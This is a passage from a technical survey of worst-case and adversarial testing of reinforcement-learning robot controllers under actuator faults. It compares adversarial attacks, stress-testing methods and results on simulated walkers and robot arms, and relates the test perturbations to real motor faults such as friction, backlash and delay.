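Lee and colleagues ran their main comparison on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with one command for up and down and another for left and right. With a budget of B = 3 and a window of five steps, only the look-ahead attack lowered the reward of a PPO controller. With B = 5, the myopic attack also visibly lowered it, but the look-ahead attack did much more damage. The difference shrank at larger budgets, where either attack ruined the landing. Spreading the same budget over ten steps weakened both attacks.

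The results on Hopper, HalfCheetah and a two-legged walker mostly showed the same pattern. These results date from 2019, and the Lunar Lander comparison used only ten episodes per setting, enough to show a large gap but not to measure it precisely.

The attacks also showed which actuator mattered most. In nearly every Lunar Lander episode, the look-ahead attack changed the up-down command more than the left-right one. In one episode the craft landed, lifted off again and hovered until time ran out, burning fuel that counted against its reward. A search for fixed faults can also show which actuator matters most, but these attacks show when each one matters as well.

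### An adversary that learns

A year later, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, dropped the need for the controller's weights. They trained a second neural network by reinforcement learning to choose what to add to the commands. Its task was to steer a simulated robot to a target of the adversary's choosing while the controller tried to drive to its own goal. At each time step the adversary received the reward

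r_t = D_{t−1} − D_t − I

where D is the distance to the adversary's target and I is 1 if the robot is at its own goal and 0 otherwise. Reaching the target earned a reward of 1.

This adversary must be trained on a working copy of the controller and the simulator, and it must be able to read and alter the commands. Its training took 5 million time steps, as many as the controller's. A large change to the controller would probably require retraining the adversary.

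They tested two versions. One saw the robot's sensor readings, its commands and the distance to the target. The other saw only the commands and the distance. Each 1,000-step episode gave the robot a new pair of goals whenever it reached either one, so the score is the number of goals reached per episode. The figures below are for pairs at least 0.5 apart:

| Robot | What the adversary saw | Adversary's targets reached | Controller's goals reached |
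|---|---|---|---|
| Point | Sensors and commands | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Point | Commands only | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Car | Sensors and commands | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Car | Commands only | 5.5 | 4.7 |

On both robots, the adversary was stronger when it received only the commands than when it also received the sensor readings. The best possible adversary could ignore the extra readings and do at least as well with them, so the difference must come from training. On the Point robot, four of the five training runs succeeded with commands only, compared with two of five when sensor readings were added. A tester who trained only one adversary and saw it fail could easily conclude that the controller was robust when the training run had simply gone badly.

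An adversary that changes commands also has a harder task than one that falsifies sensor readings, because the controller still receives the robot's true state and its next command tends to undo the last perturbation. Lee and colleagues found that controllers that often issued commands at the edge of the permitted range resisted the attack better.

An adversary that steers the robot towards a target is suited to testing for one particular danger, such as whether motor errors could drive the robot into a marked-off area. For a general test of actuator faults, an adversary that lowers the controller's reward is the more natural choice.

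### Two games between controller and adversary

Tessler and colleagues set up the problem as a game in which both sides learn. The controller's policy π tries to raise the total reward and the adversary's policy π̄ tries to lower it:

max over π, min over π̄: E[Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a^exec_t)]

Here γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count less. Under replacement, the executed action a^exec is the adversary's action ā with probability α and the controller's action a otherwise. Under blending, a^exec is always the weighted average (1 − α)a + αā.

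With α = 0.1, the replacement adversary controls about 100 of 1,000 steps, chosen at random. The chance that it controls any particular run of five consecutive steps is 1 in 100,000, so it can produce jolts but almost never a lasting fault.

The blending adversary acts at every step but only weakly. If commands range from −1 to 1, it can turn a command of 1 into 0.8, the same result as δ = −0.2 in the multiplicative formula.

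The games also differ in theory. Under replacement, only one side's action counts at each step, so neither side gains from predicting the other's action, and a deterministic controller can be optimal. Under blending, the two actions combine, so an adversary that can predict the command can choose the most harmful addition to it. The best controller may then have to randomise to make its commands harder to predict.

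The adversary sees the robot's state and learns from the same reward estimates as the controller, so this method requires full access during training. Tessler and colleagues tried values of α from 0.01 to 0.2 on Hopper, then tested the trained controllers without an adversary on bodies heavier or lighter than the one used in training. Replacement worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15, while blending showed no clear pattern. On a pole-balancing task, replacement did worse than ordinary training, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the controller to learn the task at all. Their tests used changed masses and random noise, so they provide little evidence about how the controllers would handle a motor that stays weak.

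### Why the worst fault jumps between extremes

When an adversary has only the limit ε to respect, it tends to use the largest perturbation allowed and to reverse it abruptly. For a small multiplicative fault, the change in future reward is roughly

change in reward ≈ Σ_i g_i a_i δ_i

where g_i is the amount by which future reward would rise if actuator i delivered slightly more. Each term is a straight line in δ_i, and a straight line has its lowest point at one end of the range. The most harmful choice is therefore

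δ_i = −ε · sign(g_i a_i)

Under this approximation, an intermediate value of δ_i is never better than the better of its two limits. When g_i a_i changes sign, the best δ_i jumps from one limit to the other. A walking joint reverses at least twice in every stride, so these jumps can be frequent.

Wear and heat change a motor's torque far more slowly than this adversary can. Suppose a motor loses 30% of its torque over ten minutes as it heats up. At 50 commands per second, that is a change of 0.00001 per time step. An adversary with ε = 0.3 can change the same motor's torque by 0.6 in one step. Gear wear takes months, so it is effectively constant during any simulated walk.

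When a fault can vary from moment to moment, its timing may account for much of the harm. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on the sensor readings of simulated quadrupeds, mainly those for the body's orientation and the front legs. The perturbations rose and fell periodically, possibly in time with the robot's steps. The torque loss from a weak motor also rises and falls with the stride, but it always acts in the same direction and cannot be timed to the moment when a foot lands.

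Some faults change quickly. A loose connector can cut a motor out for a fraction of a second, and backlash appears whenever the motor reverses. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) simulates some changing faults by altering the parameters of a MuJoCo simulation as it runs. An actuator can fail instantly or gradually, with a chosen severity and duration. Each fault takes a few numbers to describe, rather than one for every time step. A worst-case search over the affected joint, start time, speed of onset and final severity would therefore be about as small as the searches for fixed faults, and could still find when a sudden failure does the most harm.

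### Limits on how the fault may change

The look-ahead attack's budget B limits the total perturbation over time. This rules out an adversary that makes large perturbations at every step, but it favours short bursts over lasting faults. For example, a budget of 50 would allow a complete loss in one joint for ten steps, which adds up to 10, but not a worn motor's 30% loss sustained for 1,000 steps, which adds up to 300.

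A smoothness penalty addresses the speed of change directly:

minimise E[Σ_t R_t] + λ Σ_t ‖δ_t − δ_{t−1}‖²

λ sets how large the penalty is for changing the fault. At λ = 0, the adversary may switch faults freely, and as λ grows, the solution approaches a fixed fault. Shi and colleagues used a smoothness penalty in attacks on a quadruped's controller in 2024.

A hard limit on the change per step, |δ_{t,i} − δ_{t−1,i}| ≤ ρ, serves the same purpose and is easier to relate to a physical motor. In the switching example, errors can grow over two steps by a factor of at most 0.36(1 + ρ/2)². They can keep growing only if this factor exceeds 1, which requires ρ > 1.33, so the fault must be able to change by more than two-thirds of the full range of d in a single step.

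Walking needs a much stricter limit. At 50 Hz, a half-second stride lasts 25 control steps. With ρ = 0.05, a fault can still swing from −0.3 to +0.3 in 12 steps, fast enough to oscillate in time with the stride. With ρ = 0.0001, the fault can change by at most 0.1 in a 1,000-step episode, which is close to a fixed fault. Running the search at several values of ρ would show how much of the harm comes from fast changes.

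Another remedy limits how often the adversary acts. Zhang, Cao and colleagues, in *Keep on Going*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, trained such a selective adversary against controllers for the Unitree G1 humanoid. At each step it chooses a switch z_t, which is 1 for attack and 0 for no attack, along with a perturbation for the sensor readings and another for the commands. The robot then executes

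π(s_t + z_t δ^s_t) + z_t δ^a_t

and the adversary maximises its own reward R̂, which it earns mainly by making the robot fall, under a limit N on the number of attacks:

maximise E[Σ_t R̂_t], subject to Σ_t z_t ≤ N

A hard limit is awkward to train with, so they charge a price for each attack instead:

maximise E[Σ_t R̂_t] − λ Σ_t z_t

A higher λ leads to fewer attacks. The adversary observes the robot's state and learns by trial and error against a frozen copy of the controller, so it does not need the network's weights to choose an attack.

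Zhang and colleagues compared the attack with random perturbations of the same kinds and within the same limits. Controllers trained under random perturbations completed 94.4% of their simulated tasks when the perturbations were random and 0% against the selective adversary. The adversary attacked a larger share of steps on stairs than on flat ground, and a larger share during dancing than during simple walking. In one run, it did not attack until the robot was about to move from flat ground onto stairs, and a few attacked steps then made the robot fall.

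Because the adversary altered sensor readings and commands together, the drop to 0% does not show what actuator faults alone could do. The penalty per attack also discourages lasting faults, as does the budget B. A worn motor would have z_t = 1 at every step and incur a penalty of λ each time. A tester interested in lasting faults could instead penalize changes in the switch, with λ Σ_t |z_t − z_{t−1}|. A motor that failed once and stayed weak would then incur a single penalty of λ.

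### Looking for the most probable failure

Budgets and penalties make faults smaller, smoother or rarer, but they do not measure how likely a fault is. Adaptive stress testing does, by looking for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, a separate group led by Ritchie Lee at NASA, developed it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Their reason for including probability was that a simulated adversary can nearly always force a failure, for instance by making an oncoming car swerve at the last moment. In symbols, the method solves

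maximise over x_0, x_1, …: Π_t p(x_t | s_t), subject to the run ending in failure

where x_t is the disturbance at time t and p(x_t | s_t) is its probability density in state s_t. A reinforcement learning program chooses the disturbances and receives these rewards:

- log p(x_t | s_t) at every step before the end
- a constant of zero or more if the run ends in failure
- −m if the run ends without failure, where m measures how far it was from failing

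Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that fail, the most probable one receives the highest total reward. If the difference between the last two rewards is large enough, even a very improbable failure receives more than a run with no failure. The miss distance m, such as the lowest height of a walking robot's torso, guides the program's search until it finds a failure.

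The method needs a probability model of the disturbances, but not the controller's weights or access to the simulator's internal state. The search program can pass random seeds to the simulator, which turns them into disturbances and reports their probability. Replaying the same seeds returns the simulation to the same moment. Lee and colleagues explored sequences of seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures and concentrates on the most promising branches. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) later reported that, in driving tests, deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more probable than those found by tree search, and found them more efficiently.

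The most probable failure can differ from the most harmful one. Suppose, for example, that on each stride a robot's motor is healthy with probability 0.8999, weak with probability 0.1 and dead with probability 0.0001. The robot falls on any stride with a dead motor, or on the third weak stride in a row. It earns one point for each stride it completes.

| Sequence | Points before the fall | Probability | Sum of logs |
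|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 0 | 0.0001 | −9.2 |
| Weak, weak, weak | 2 | 0.001 | −6.9 |
| Weak, weak, dead | 2 | 0.000001 | −13.8 |

A search for the lowest reward selects the dead motor on the first stride, because the robot falls before it collects any reward. Adaptive stress testing selects the three strides with a weak motor, which are ten times as likely as the dead motor. An engineer who could fix only one of these problems should probably choose the weak motor.

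Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. This bound holds only if the search has found the true maximum. It applies to each sequence separately, so the total probability of failure can be higher, because many improbable sequences can add up. In the example, the robot falls within ten strides about 0.8% of the time, eight times the probability of the most likely single sequence.

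For worn motors, the main difficulty is the probability model. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent. But if a motor weakens with probability 0.001 on any stride and never recovers, three weak strides from the start have a probability of 0.001. Treating them as independent events would give one in a billion, and the search would return the dead motor instead, although that failure is really ten times less likely than the three weak strides. The tester can avoid this by making the motor's condition part of the state s_t. Once the motor is weak, another weak stride is then almost certain and barely lowers the probability of the sequence.

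The closest published case to an actuator fault is Koren and colleagues' test of a cart that balances a pole. A neural network controls the horizontal force on the cart, and the search program adds a disturbance force at every time step, as a faulty motor might. The controller fails if the pole tips too far or the cart moves too far from its starting point. The search program receives a penalty of 10,000 for each run without a failure, plus up to 1,000 more depending on how far the final state was from failing.

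Not all recent testing of robot policies searches over time. *ROBOGATE* (2026) looks for combinations of eight or more settings at which a policy begins to fail, and contrasts this with adaptive stress testing, which looks for sequences of events. Searching over fixed settings is reasonable for a motor that stays weak for the whole run, but it would miss a motor that fails halfway through a step.

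Lee and colleagues also extended their method to compare two systems. The program simulates both systems side by side and searches for the most probable sequence that makes the new one fail but not the old one. They applied it to a new collision-avoidance system and its predecessor. The same procedure could check whether a retrained walking controller has become vulnerable to motor faults that the earlier version survived.

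## How much worse is the worst fault than a random one?

On simulated walking robots, a random fixed fault reduces a controller's reward by between a sixth and just over a third on average. The worst fault that a search finds removes between two-fifths and all of the reward. These figures come from Ayabe and colleagues, who trained controllers for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant with six learning methods. They ran each controller for 1,000 episodes without a fault, 1,000 with a new random fault in each episode, and 1,000 with the fault that differential evolution had found for that controller.

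Three of the methods learn online: PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC) and twin-delayed DDPG (TD3). The other three learn offline, from recordings of a well-trained "expert" controller. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) chooses among actions close to the recorded ones. TD3+BC is TD3 with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) uses only the recordings to estimate how good each situation is, which avoids estimating the value of actions that aren't in them. Each row of the table averages three methods, with ε = 0.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.5 for Ant.

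| Robot | Training | No fault | Random fault | Worst fault found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Offline | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| Hopper | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
| HalfCheetah | Offline | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| HalfCheetah | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| Ant | Offline | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| Ant | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |

Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline controllers are the more vulnerable group. The results on HalfCheetah and Ant support this, but there is hardly any support from Hopper, where both groups lose about 85% of their reward under the worst fault.

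Ayabe and colleagues also chose ε based on where the offline controllers collapsed, which puts those controllers at a disadvantage in the comparison. The online controllers might collapse at a somewhat higher strength. With ε = 0.3 instead of 0.5, the offline Ant controllers averaged 4,008 under random faults and 1,689 under the worst one. They lost 62% of their reward but no longer scored below zero.

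### The spread between controllers

The averages hide large differences between controllers for the same robot. On HalfCheetah, the individual results were:

| Controller | No fault | Random fault | Worst fault found | Lost to random | Lost to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6,822 | 6,579 | 5,985 | 4% | 12% |
| TD3 | 7,076 | 5,801 | 3,713 | 18% | 48% |
| SAC | 7,664 | 5,610 | 2,841 | 27% | 63% |
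| TD3+BC | 11,713 | 9,034 | 1,227 | 23% | 90% |
| IQL | 9,316 | 6,198 | 313 | 33% | 97% |
| BCQ | 11,414 | 8,036 | 244 | 30% | 98% |

An engineer who chose by mean reward under random faults would prefer BCQ to PPO, but PPO scores about 25 times as much as BCQ under the worst fault. The percentage of reward lost to random faults does not reliably predict the loss under the worst fault either. TD3+BC loses a smaller percentage than SAC under random faults but a much larger one under the worst fault.

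The three fragile controllers are also the fastest when healthy, and a fast gait may leave less room for error. The HalfCheetah results can't separate that explanation from the effect of offline training. Ant is a better test because its online controllers earn more reward than the offline ones when healthy and still lose less to the worst fault, which speed can't explain. Ayabe and colleagues attribute the difference to the many awkward postures a robot passes through when it learns by trial and error, whereas recordings of an expert contain few of them.

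### Broader training data

To test this explanation, Ayabe and colleagues trained the offline methods on two more sets of recordings. The medium set comes from a less trained controller and is as large as the expert set. The medium-expert set combines the medium and expert sets.

| Robot | Recordings | No fault | Random fault | Worst fault found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Expert | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
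| Hopper | Medium-expert | 2,289 | 1,359 | 462 |
| Hopper | Medium | 1,733 | 1,389 | 649 |
| HalfCheetah | Expert | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium-expert | 9,756 | 7,439 | 1,817 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium | 5,536 | 5,103 | 3,281 |
| Ant | Expert | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| Ant | Medium-expert | 4,323 | 3,483 | 1,459 |
| Ant | Medium | 3,980 | 3,247 | 1,711 |

(For Hopper with medium-expert recordings, the paper prints averages of 1,262 under random faults and 700 under the worst one. Neither matches its individual results. Under the worst fault BCQ scored 453, TD3+BC 500 and IQL 432, which gives 462.)

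Controllers trained on the medium set withstood the worst fault better than those trained on the expert set in all nine combinations of robot and method. They also beat the medium-expert controllers in eight of the nine, despite being trained on half as much data, so the quantity of data does not explain their advantage.

Ayabe and colleagues measured variety by sorting the expert and medium recordings into 100 clusters of similar postures and commands. On HalfCheetah and Ant, the expert recordings are concentrated in fewer clusters than the medium ones. On Hopper, the two sets are about equally varied, and the medium set's gain in points was smallest there.

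A controller that imitates a mediocre runner also runs more slowly, so variety is not the only difference. The medium-expert set helps separate the two effects because it adds variety without removing the expert's gait. On HalfCheetah, TD3+BC scores about 11,700 when healthy with either the expert or the medium-expert set, and the added variety raises its score under the worst fault from 1,227 to 2,273. Training on the medium set alone raises that score further, to 3,568, but halves the healthy score to 5,739. Much of HalfCheetah's gain may therefore come from the slower gait. On Ant, adding the medium recordings raises TD3+BC's worst-fault score from −1,209 to 1,837 and lowers its healthy score by only 3%, which is good evidence that variety helps there.

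### Why random tests miss rare weaknesses

Suppose that a share p of all allowed faults makes a controller fail. The chance that n independent random faults all miss this failure region is

(1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the tester needs about 3/p faults. How small p is depends mostly on how many joints must go wrong together. Suppose a controller fails only if every joint's δ_i lies in the tenth of its range next to one particular end, for example between +0.4 and +0.5 when ε = 0.5. The failure region is then a small box in one corner of the allowed set, and its share of the set is 0.1 raised to the number of joints:

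| Robot | Joints | Chance that one random fault hits the box | Chance that 1,000 random faults all miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 37% |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| Ant | 8 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 99.999% |

For Ant, it would take about 300 million random faults to have a 95% chance of hitting this box at least once. Real failure regions are often larger. If only two of Ant's eight joints have to be near their limits, each random fault has a 1 in 100 chance of landing in the region, and a short random test will find the weakness.

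Failures this rare do occur in learned controllers. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind tested simulated humanoids whose only task was to stand. The tests varied the starting posture but included no motor faults. After only 300,000 training episodes, the typical controller fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 10,000 random episodes would most likely have seen no falls.

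To find falls faster, Uesato and colleagues trained a second network on falls from early in the controller's training, when it fell often. This network predicts how likely a fall is from a given starting posture. Their program then draws many random postures and simulates only the one that the network rates as most dangerous. This method found a fall in 33 episodes, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing needed. It relies on the finished controller failing in ways similar to its earlier versions.

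Testers can also use the same predictor to estimate how often falls happen, which they cannot do with a search by differential evolution. The program draws dangerous postures more often than they would naturally occur and gives each fall a smaller weight to compensate. A fall from a posture drawn 100 times as often as it would naturally occur counts as a hundredth of a fall. As long as every posture keeps some chance of being drawn, the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the true failure rate, and a poor predictor only makes it noisier. A tester with a realistic distribution of motor faults could apply the same method to them.

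### Average against minimum

The random column in these tables averages the scores of many faults, while the last column is the lowest score a search found. Some gap would appear even if differential evolution were no better than random sampling, because the worst of several thousand random faults is also much worse than the average one. To measure what the search adds, a tester should draw as many random faults as the search tried, score them the same way, pick the worst and run it again on fresh episodes.

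Ayabe and colleagues did not compare their search with an equal number of random faults, but the likely result depends on the number of joints. Their search ran for 30 generations, or 1,350 candidate faults for Hopper, 2,700 for HalfCheetah and 3,600 for Ant. If the worst fault sits in a corner of the allowed set, about one of 1,350 random faults for Hopper should have all three joints within 9% of their range from that corner. The distance grows to 27% for HalfCheetah and 36% for Ant, so the nearest random fault on Ant may be as mild as +0.14 on some joints where the worst fault is +0.5. Random draws should therefore do nearly as well as a search on Hopper but worse on the other two. In the only equal-time comparison, by Otomo and colleagues, differential evolution did better than random draws on Ant but not on Humanoid.

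The published standard deviations also suggest that the random tests contained useful information beyond their averages. PPO's random-fault episodes on HalfCheetah had a mean of 6,579 and a standard deviation of only 161. If the scores were normally distributed, the lowest of 1,000 would be about 6,060, close to the 5,985 that the search found. BCQ's episodes had a standard deviation of 3,179, and under the same assumption about seven of its 1,000 random episodes would have scored 244 or less. The true distributions are surely not normal, but a tester who looked at the lowest scores would probably have ranked PPO above BCQ without any search.

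On Hopper, severe failures are fairly common even under random faults. TD3+BC scores about 3,600 when healthy and 424 under the worst fault, and its random-fault episodes average 2,027. If each of those episodes were either a full run scoring 3,600 or an early fall scoring 424, about half would be falls, and the standard deviation would be about 1,590, which is fairly close to the measured 1,394. For this controller, the search mostly finds the kind of failure that about half of random faults already cause.

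### Low reward is not the same as a fall

Under the worst fault, the Hopper controllers trained on expert recordings or online all scored between 282 and 487, with small standard deviations (4 points for BCQ). With each controller, the robot evidently fell early and at nearly the same moment every time.

The negative scores on Ant must have a different cause, because an Ant that fell at the first step would score about zero. With ε = 0.5 and every command at its limit, the effort penalty reaches its maximum of 9 points per step, and the Ant earns 1 point per step for staying up. An Ant going nowhere would need at least 160 steps to reach −1,280. The simulator did not end the episode at once, and the Ant may have been pushing hard without getting anywhere or moving backwards.

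Part of the loss may come from a larger penalty for effort rather than worse walking. Ayabe and colleagues compute the reward from the executed action, so a fault that raises the torque also raises this penalty. Suppose Ant's controller commands 0.5 at all eight joints. The penalty is 0.5 × 8 × 0.5² = 1 point per step. If a fault of +0.5 raises each command to 0.75, the penalty rises to 2.25. Over 1,000 steps the robot loses an extra 1,250 points, even if it walks as before. Otomo and colleagues found that the worst fault for their Ant does raise the torque at most joints, though they also saw that the robot tended to fall. On HalfCheetah the penalty is a fifth as large and could grow by at most about 400 points, so nearly all of the drop from 11,414 to 244 must come from worse running.

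Uesato and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by counting an episode as a failure only if the humanoid's head dropped below a fixed height. For walking robots, reporting the share of episodes that end in a fall and the distance covered before the fall would clear up most of what the reward leaves unclear.

### Evidence that controllers tolerate action disturbances

Earlier tests seem to suggest the opposite. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) found that learned controllers withstand disturbed actions better than disturbed sensor readings or outside forces. Their main task was balancing a pole on a cart. They disturbed the motor force, the sensor readings or the pole with white noise, a lasting step, a short impulse, a sawtooth wave or a triangle wave. They increased each disturbance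 until every controller failed, averaging results over 25 episodes at each level.

White noise on the motor force did little harm. Steps did far more, though the PPO controller kept nearly its full score for steps of up to 5 newtons. Impulses were about as damaging as steps, which surprised Glossop and colleagues because an impulse lasts only two time steps. Two of the four controllers had trained against adversaries, one of them using Pinto and colleagues' method, but they did not consistently outperform the other two.

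These results are compatible with the collapse of HalfCheetah and Ant, because white noise pushes in both directions and largely cancels out, whereas a fixed fault does not. If the controller makes no corrections, 100 random pushes of typical size σ add up to about 10σ, while 100 pushes of size σ in one direction add up to 100σ.

The cart also has only one motor, so there are no harmful combinations of joints for a search to find. One random draw in ten falls in the tenth of the range nearest a given end, and a tester can try every strength in turn, as Glossop and colleagues did.

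Their ranking also compares motor disturbances, which are forces in newtons, with sensor disturbances, which are errors in metres or radians. No common scale determines which sizes are equivalent. Ayabe and colleagues did not test sensor errors, so they have no competing ranking.

### Newer controllers for robot arms

Studies of vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output the motion of a robot arm, disagree in the same way. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, tested several on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and found actions to be the most fragile part. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven models, most of them newer, in 93,800 episodes on the same tasks. The models kept an average of 60.8% of their normal success rate with disturbed actions, compared with 54% to 56% with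 disturbed images, instructions or readings of the arm's own position.

The choice of disturbances probably explains much of this. Guo and colleagues added a constant offset of 0.03 to every entry of the action, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the success rate of the model π0 fell from 96.0% to 23.0%. With uniform noise of up to 0.04, redrawn at each step, the success rate was 63.5%. The offset is slightly larger than the noise's typical size of 0.023, but it probably did more harm mainly because an offset accumulates while noise averages out. Guo and colleagues also list a success rate of 31.4% under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is hard to reconcile with their other finding that noise of 0.1 stops π0 from completing any task.

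Chen and colleagues tested noise, delay and dropped commands, but not a constant offset. Delay did more harm than dropped commands in every model. On average, models kept 48% of their normal success rate under delay and 70% under dropped commands. The size of the loss again varied between models with similar normal success rates. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both completed 95% of tasks undisturbed, but 57% and 50% respectively across all 22 kinds of disturbance.

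Guo and colleagues explain the fragility much as Ayabe and colleagues do. These models learn from fixed recordings, so a single wrong movement can take the arm into a situation the recordings never covered, where further mistakes are more likely. In theory, the total error can then grow with the square of the task's length. If the controller could practise its own corrections, the error would grow at most in proportion to the length.

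Neither group searched for the worst fault during testing, so their results do not show how much worse it would be than the random ones. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of test tasks, grades random disturbances as "Easy" and adversarial ones as "Hard", but these grades are not measurements. Zhang and colleagues compared learned attacks with random perturbations under the same limits in their humanoid tests, and found that the learned attacks exposed weaknesses and disturbed the controllers more strongly.

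Computing time is one obstacle to a search on the large arm models. Guo and colleagues report about 11 seconds per episode for a model of π0's size. At that rate, the 360,000 episodes that differential evolution used on Ant would take 46 days on one machine.

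## How do the simulated perturbations compare with the ways real actuators fail?

The test formula multiplies each command by 1 + δ. To see which real faults it can represent, take the ratio of the torque that reaches the joint to the torque that the controller commanded:

r = τ′ / τ

A fixed fault of strength ε keeps r at one value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε for the whole episode. A time-varying fault can change r at every step, within the same limits. Neither Otomo and colleagues nor Ayabe and colleagues used an ε above 0.5, so r always lay between 0.5 and 1.5. Most real faults either push r outside this range or change it constantly as the robot moves.

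### Faults that change the torque

Lost torque is the closest match. Okamoto, Kera and Kawamoto (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Curriculum Dynamics Randomization for Fault-Tolerant Robot Control*, describe it as

τ′ = kτ, with k between 0 and 1

where k = 1 is a healthy actuator and k = 0 a dead one. This is the test formula with δ = k − 1, so a search with ε = 0.5 covers the milder half of the range, from k = 0.5 to k = 1. Okamoto and colleagues tested their damaged Ants on the other half, with k drawn at random between 0 and 0.5. Their tests and the later search by Otomo and colleagues, from the same group at Chiba University, have only the value k = 0.5 in common.

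Saturation leaves small commands alone and cuts off large ones at a ceiling c:

τ′ = τ if |τ| ≤ c, otherwise ±c

If an actuator saturates at a ceiling of c = 0.6, a command of 0.4 arrives in full, but a command of 1.0 arrives as 0.6. No fixed perturbation δ can produce both results. A δ that varies over time can reproduce saturation exactly, as long as the ceiling is at least half the largest command.

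Friction is more complicated. Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors*, use a standard formula for the friction torque in a simulated robot arm. (This is Sohyun Lee's group at POSTECH in South Korea, not one of the Lee groups behind the time-varying attacks and adaptive stress testing.)

τ_fric = −sign(ω) · [F_c + (F_s − F_c) · exp(−(ω/v_s)²)] − σω

Here ω is the joint's speed, F_s the friction near standstill, F_c the lower friction once the joint is moving, v_s the speed around which one gives way to the other, and σ a coefficient for drag that grows with speed. For a worn shoulder joint, they set F_s to 6.96 newton-metres (Nm), F_c to 4.35 Nm, v_s to 0.15 radians per second and σ to 0.696. These values give:

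| Command | Joint speed | Torque delivered | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Nm, driving the joint | 1 rad/s | 15.0 Nm | 0.75 |
| 20 Nm, driving the joint | 0.05 rad/s | 13.3 Nm | 0.66 |
| 8 Nm, driving the joint | 0.05 rad/s | 1.3 Nm | 0.16 |
| 20 Nm, braking the joint | 1 rad/s | 25.0 Nm | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 rad/s | 5.0 Nm against the motion | undefined |

Friction cancels most of a small command but little of a large one. When the motor brakes, friction adds to the braking and r rises above 1. Friction also slows the joint when the command is zero, and multiplying the command cannot reproduce that effect.

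Gravity-compensation error mainly affects robot arms. The controller adds enough torque at each joint to hold up the links, and an error remains if it has the weights wrong or the gripper holds an unknown object:

τ′ = τ + βg(q)

where g(q) is the gravitational torque that the controller calculates for the joint angles q, and β is the error as a fraction of it. Suppose β = 0.2 and a joint needs 30 Nm to hold the arm out horizontally, so the error is 6 Nm. To hold the arm still, the controller has to command 24 Nm, and r is 30/24 = 1.25, which a fixed δ can represent. If the joint lowers the arm with a command of 10 Nm, the same error raises r to 1.6. When β is above a third, r exceeds 1.5 even while the arm holds still. With the arm hanging straight down, the error disappears.

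### Faults that change the position or the timing

With backlash, the link's angle follows the motor's angle like this, where B is half the width of the gap between the gear teeth:

- link = motor − B, if the motor is more than B ahead of the link
- link = motor + B, if the motor is more than B behind it
- otherwise the link stays where it was

For a worn shoulder joint, Lee and colleagues set B to 0.013 radians, or 0.75 degrees. After each reversal, the motor turns twice that, 1.5 degrees, before the link follows, equivalent to about 2 cm at a hand 80 cm from the joint. During that time no torque reaches the link, so r = 0.

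Compliance is flexing in the joint. The deflection η behaves like a weight on a damped spring:

Mη″ + Dη′ + Kη = −τ

where M is the joint's inertia, D its damping and K its stiffness. Under a steady load, the deflection settles at τ/K. A load of 30 Nm bends a healthy shoulder joint in the simulation (K = 6,000 Nm per radian) by 0.3 degrees and a worn one (K = 1,200) by 1.4 degrees. Under a steady load the full torque still arrives, so r = 1 even though the arm is in the wrong place.

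A locked joint stays within a narrow band around the angle q_f at which it failed:

|q(t) − q_f| ≤ w

Jammed gears supply whatever torque is needed to hold the joint where it jammed, regardless of the command. Even δ = −1 cannot reproduce this, because the joint then either swings freely or stays at its default angle, whereas real gears can jam at any point in the stride.

Delay delivers the right torque d steps late:

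τ′(t) = τ(t − d)

At 50 commands per second, a half-second stride has 25 steps. If a joint's command reverses twice per stride and the delay is two steps, the motor pushes the wrong way for four of those 25 steps. r is negative only if δ is below −1.

| Fault | Does a fixed δ with ε = 0.5 cover it? | Does a time-varying δ with ε = 0.5 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost torque | Yes, down to k = 0.5 | Yes, down to k = 0.5 |
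| Saturation | No | Yes, if the ceiling is at least half the largest command |
| Friction | No | Only while friction is at most half the command |
| Gravity-compensation error | Only while the joint holds still and β is at most a third | Only while the error is at most half the command |
| Backlash | No | No |
| Compliance | No | No |
| Locked joint | No | No |
| Delay | No | No |

### Too much torque, but no dead motors

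The test formula also allows faults that seldom occur. Wear, heat and a weak battery normally take torque away. A motor that delivered 150% of every command would have to be much stronger than its designers thought, and it could not do so for commands above two-thirds of its ceiling. Yet the search on Ant went almost entirely in this direction. The worst fault that Otomo and colleagues found with ε = 0.5 was:

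| Leg | Hip δ | Ankle δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| 2 | +0.44 | +0.35 |
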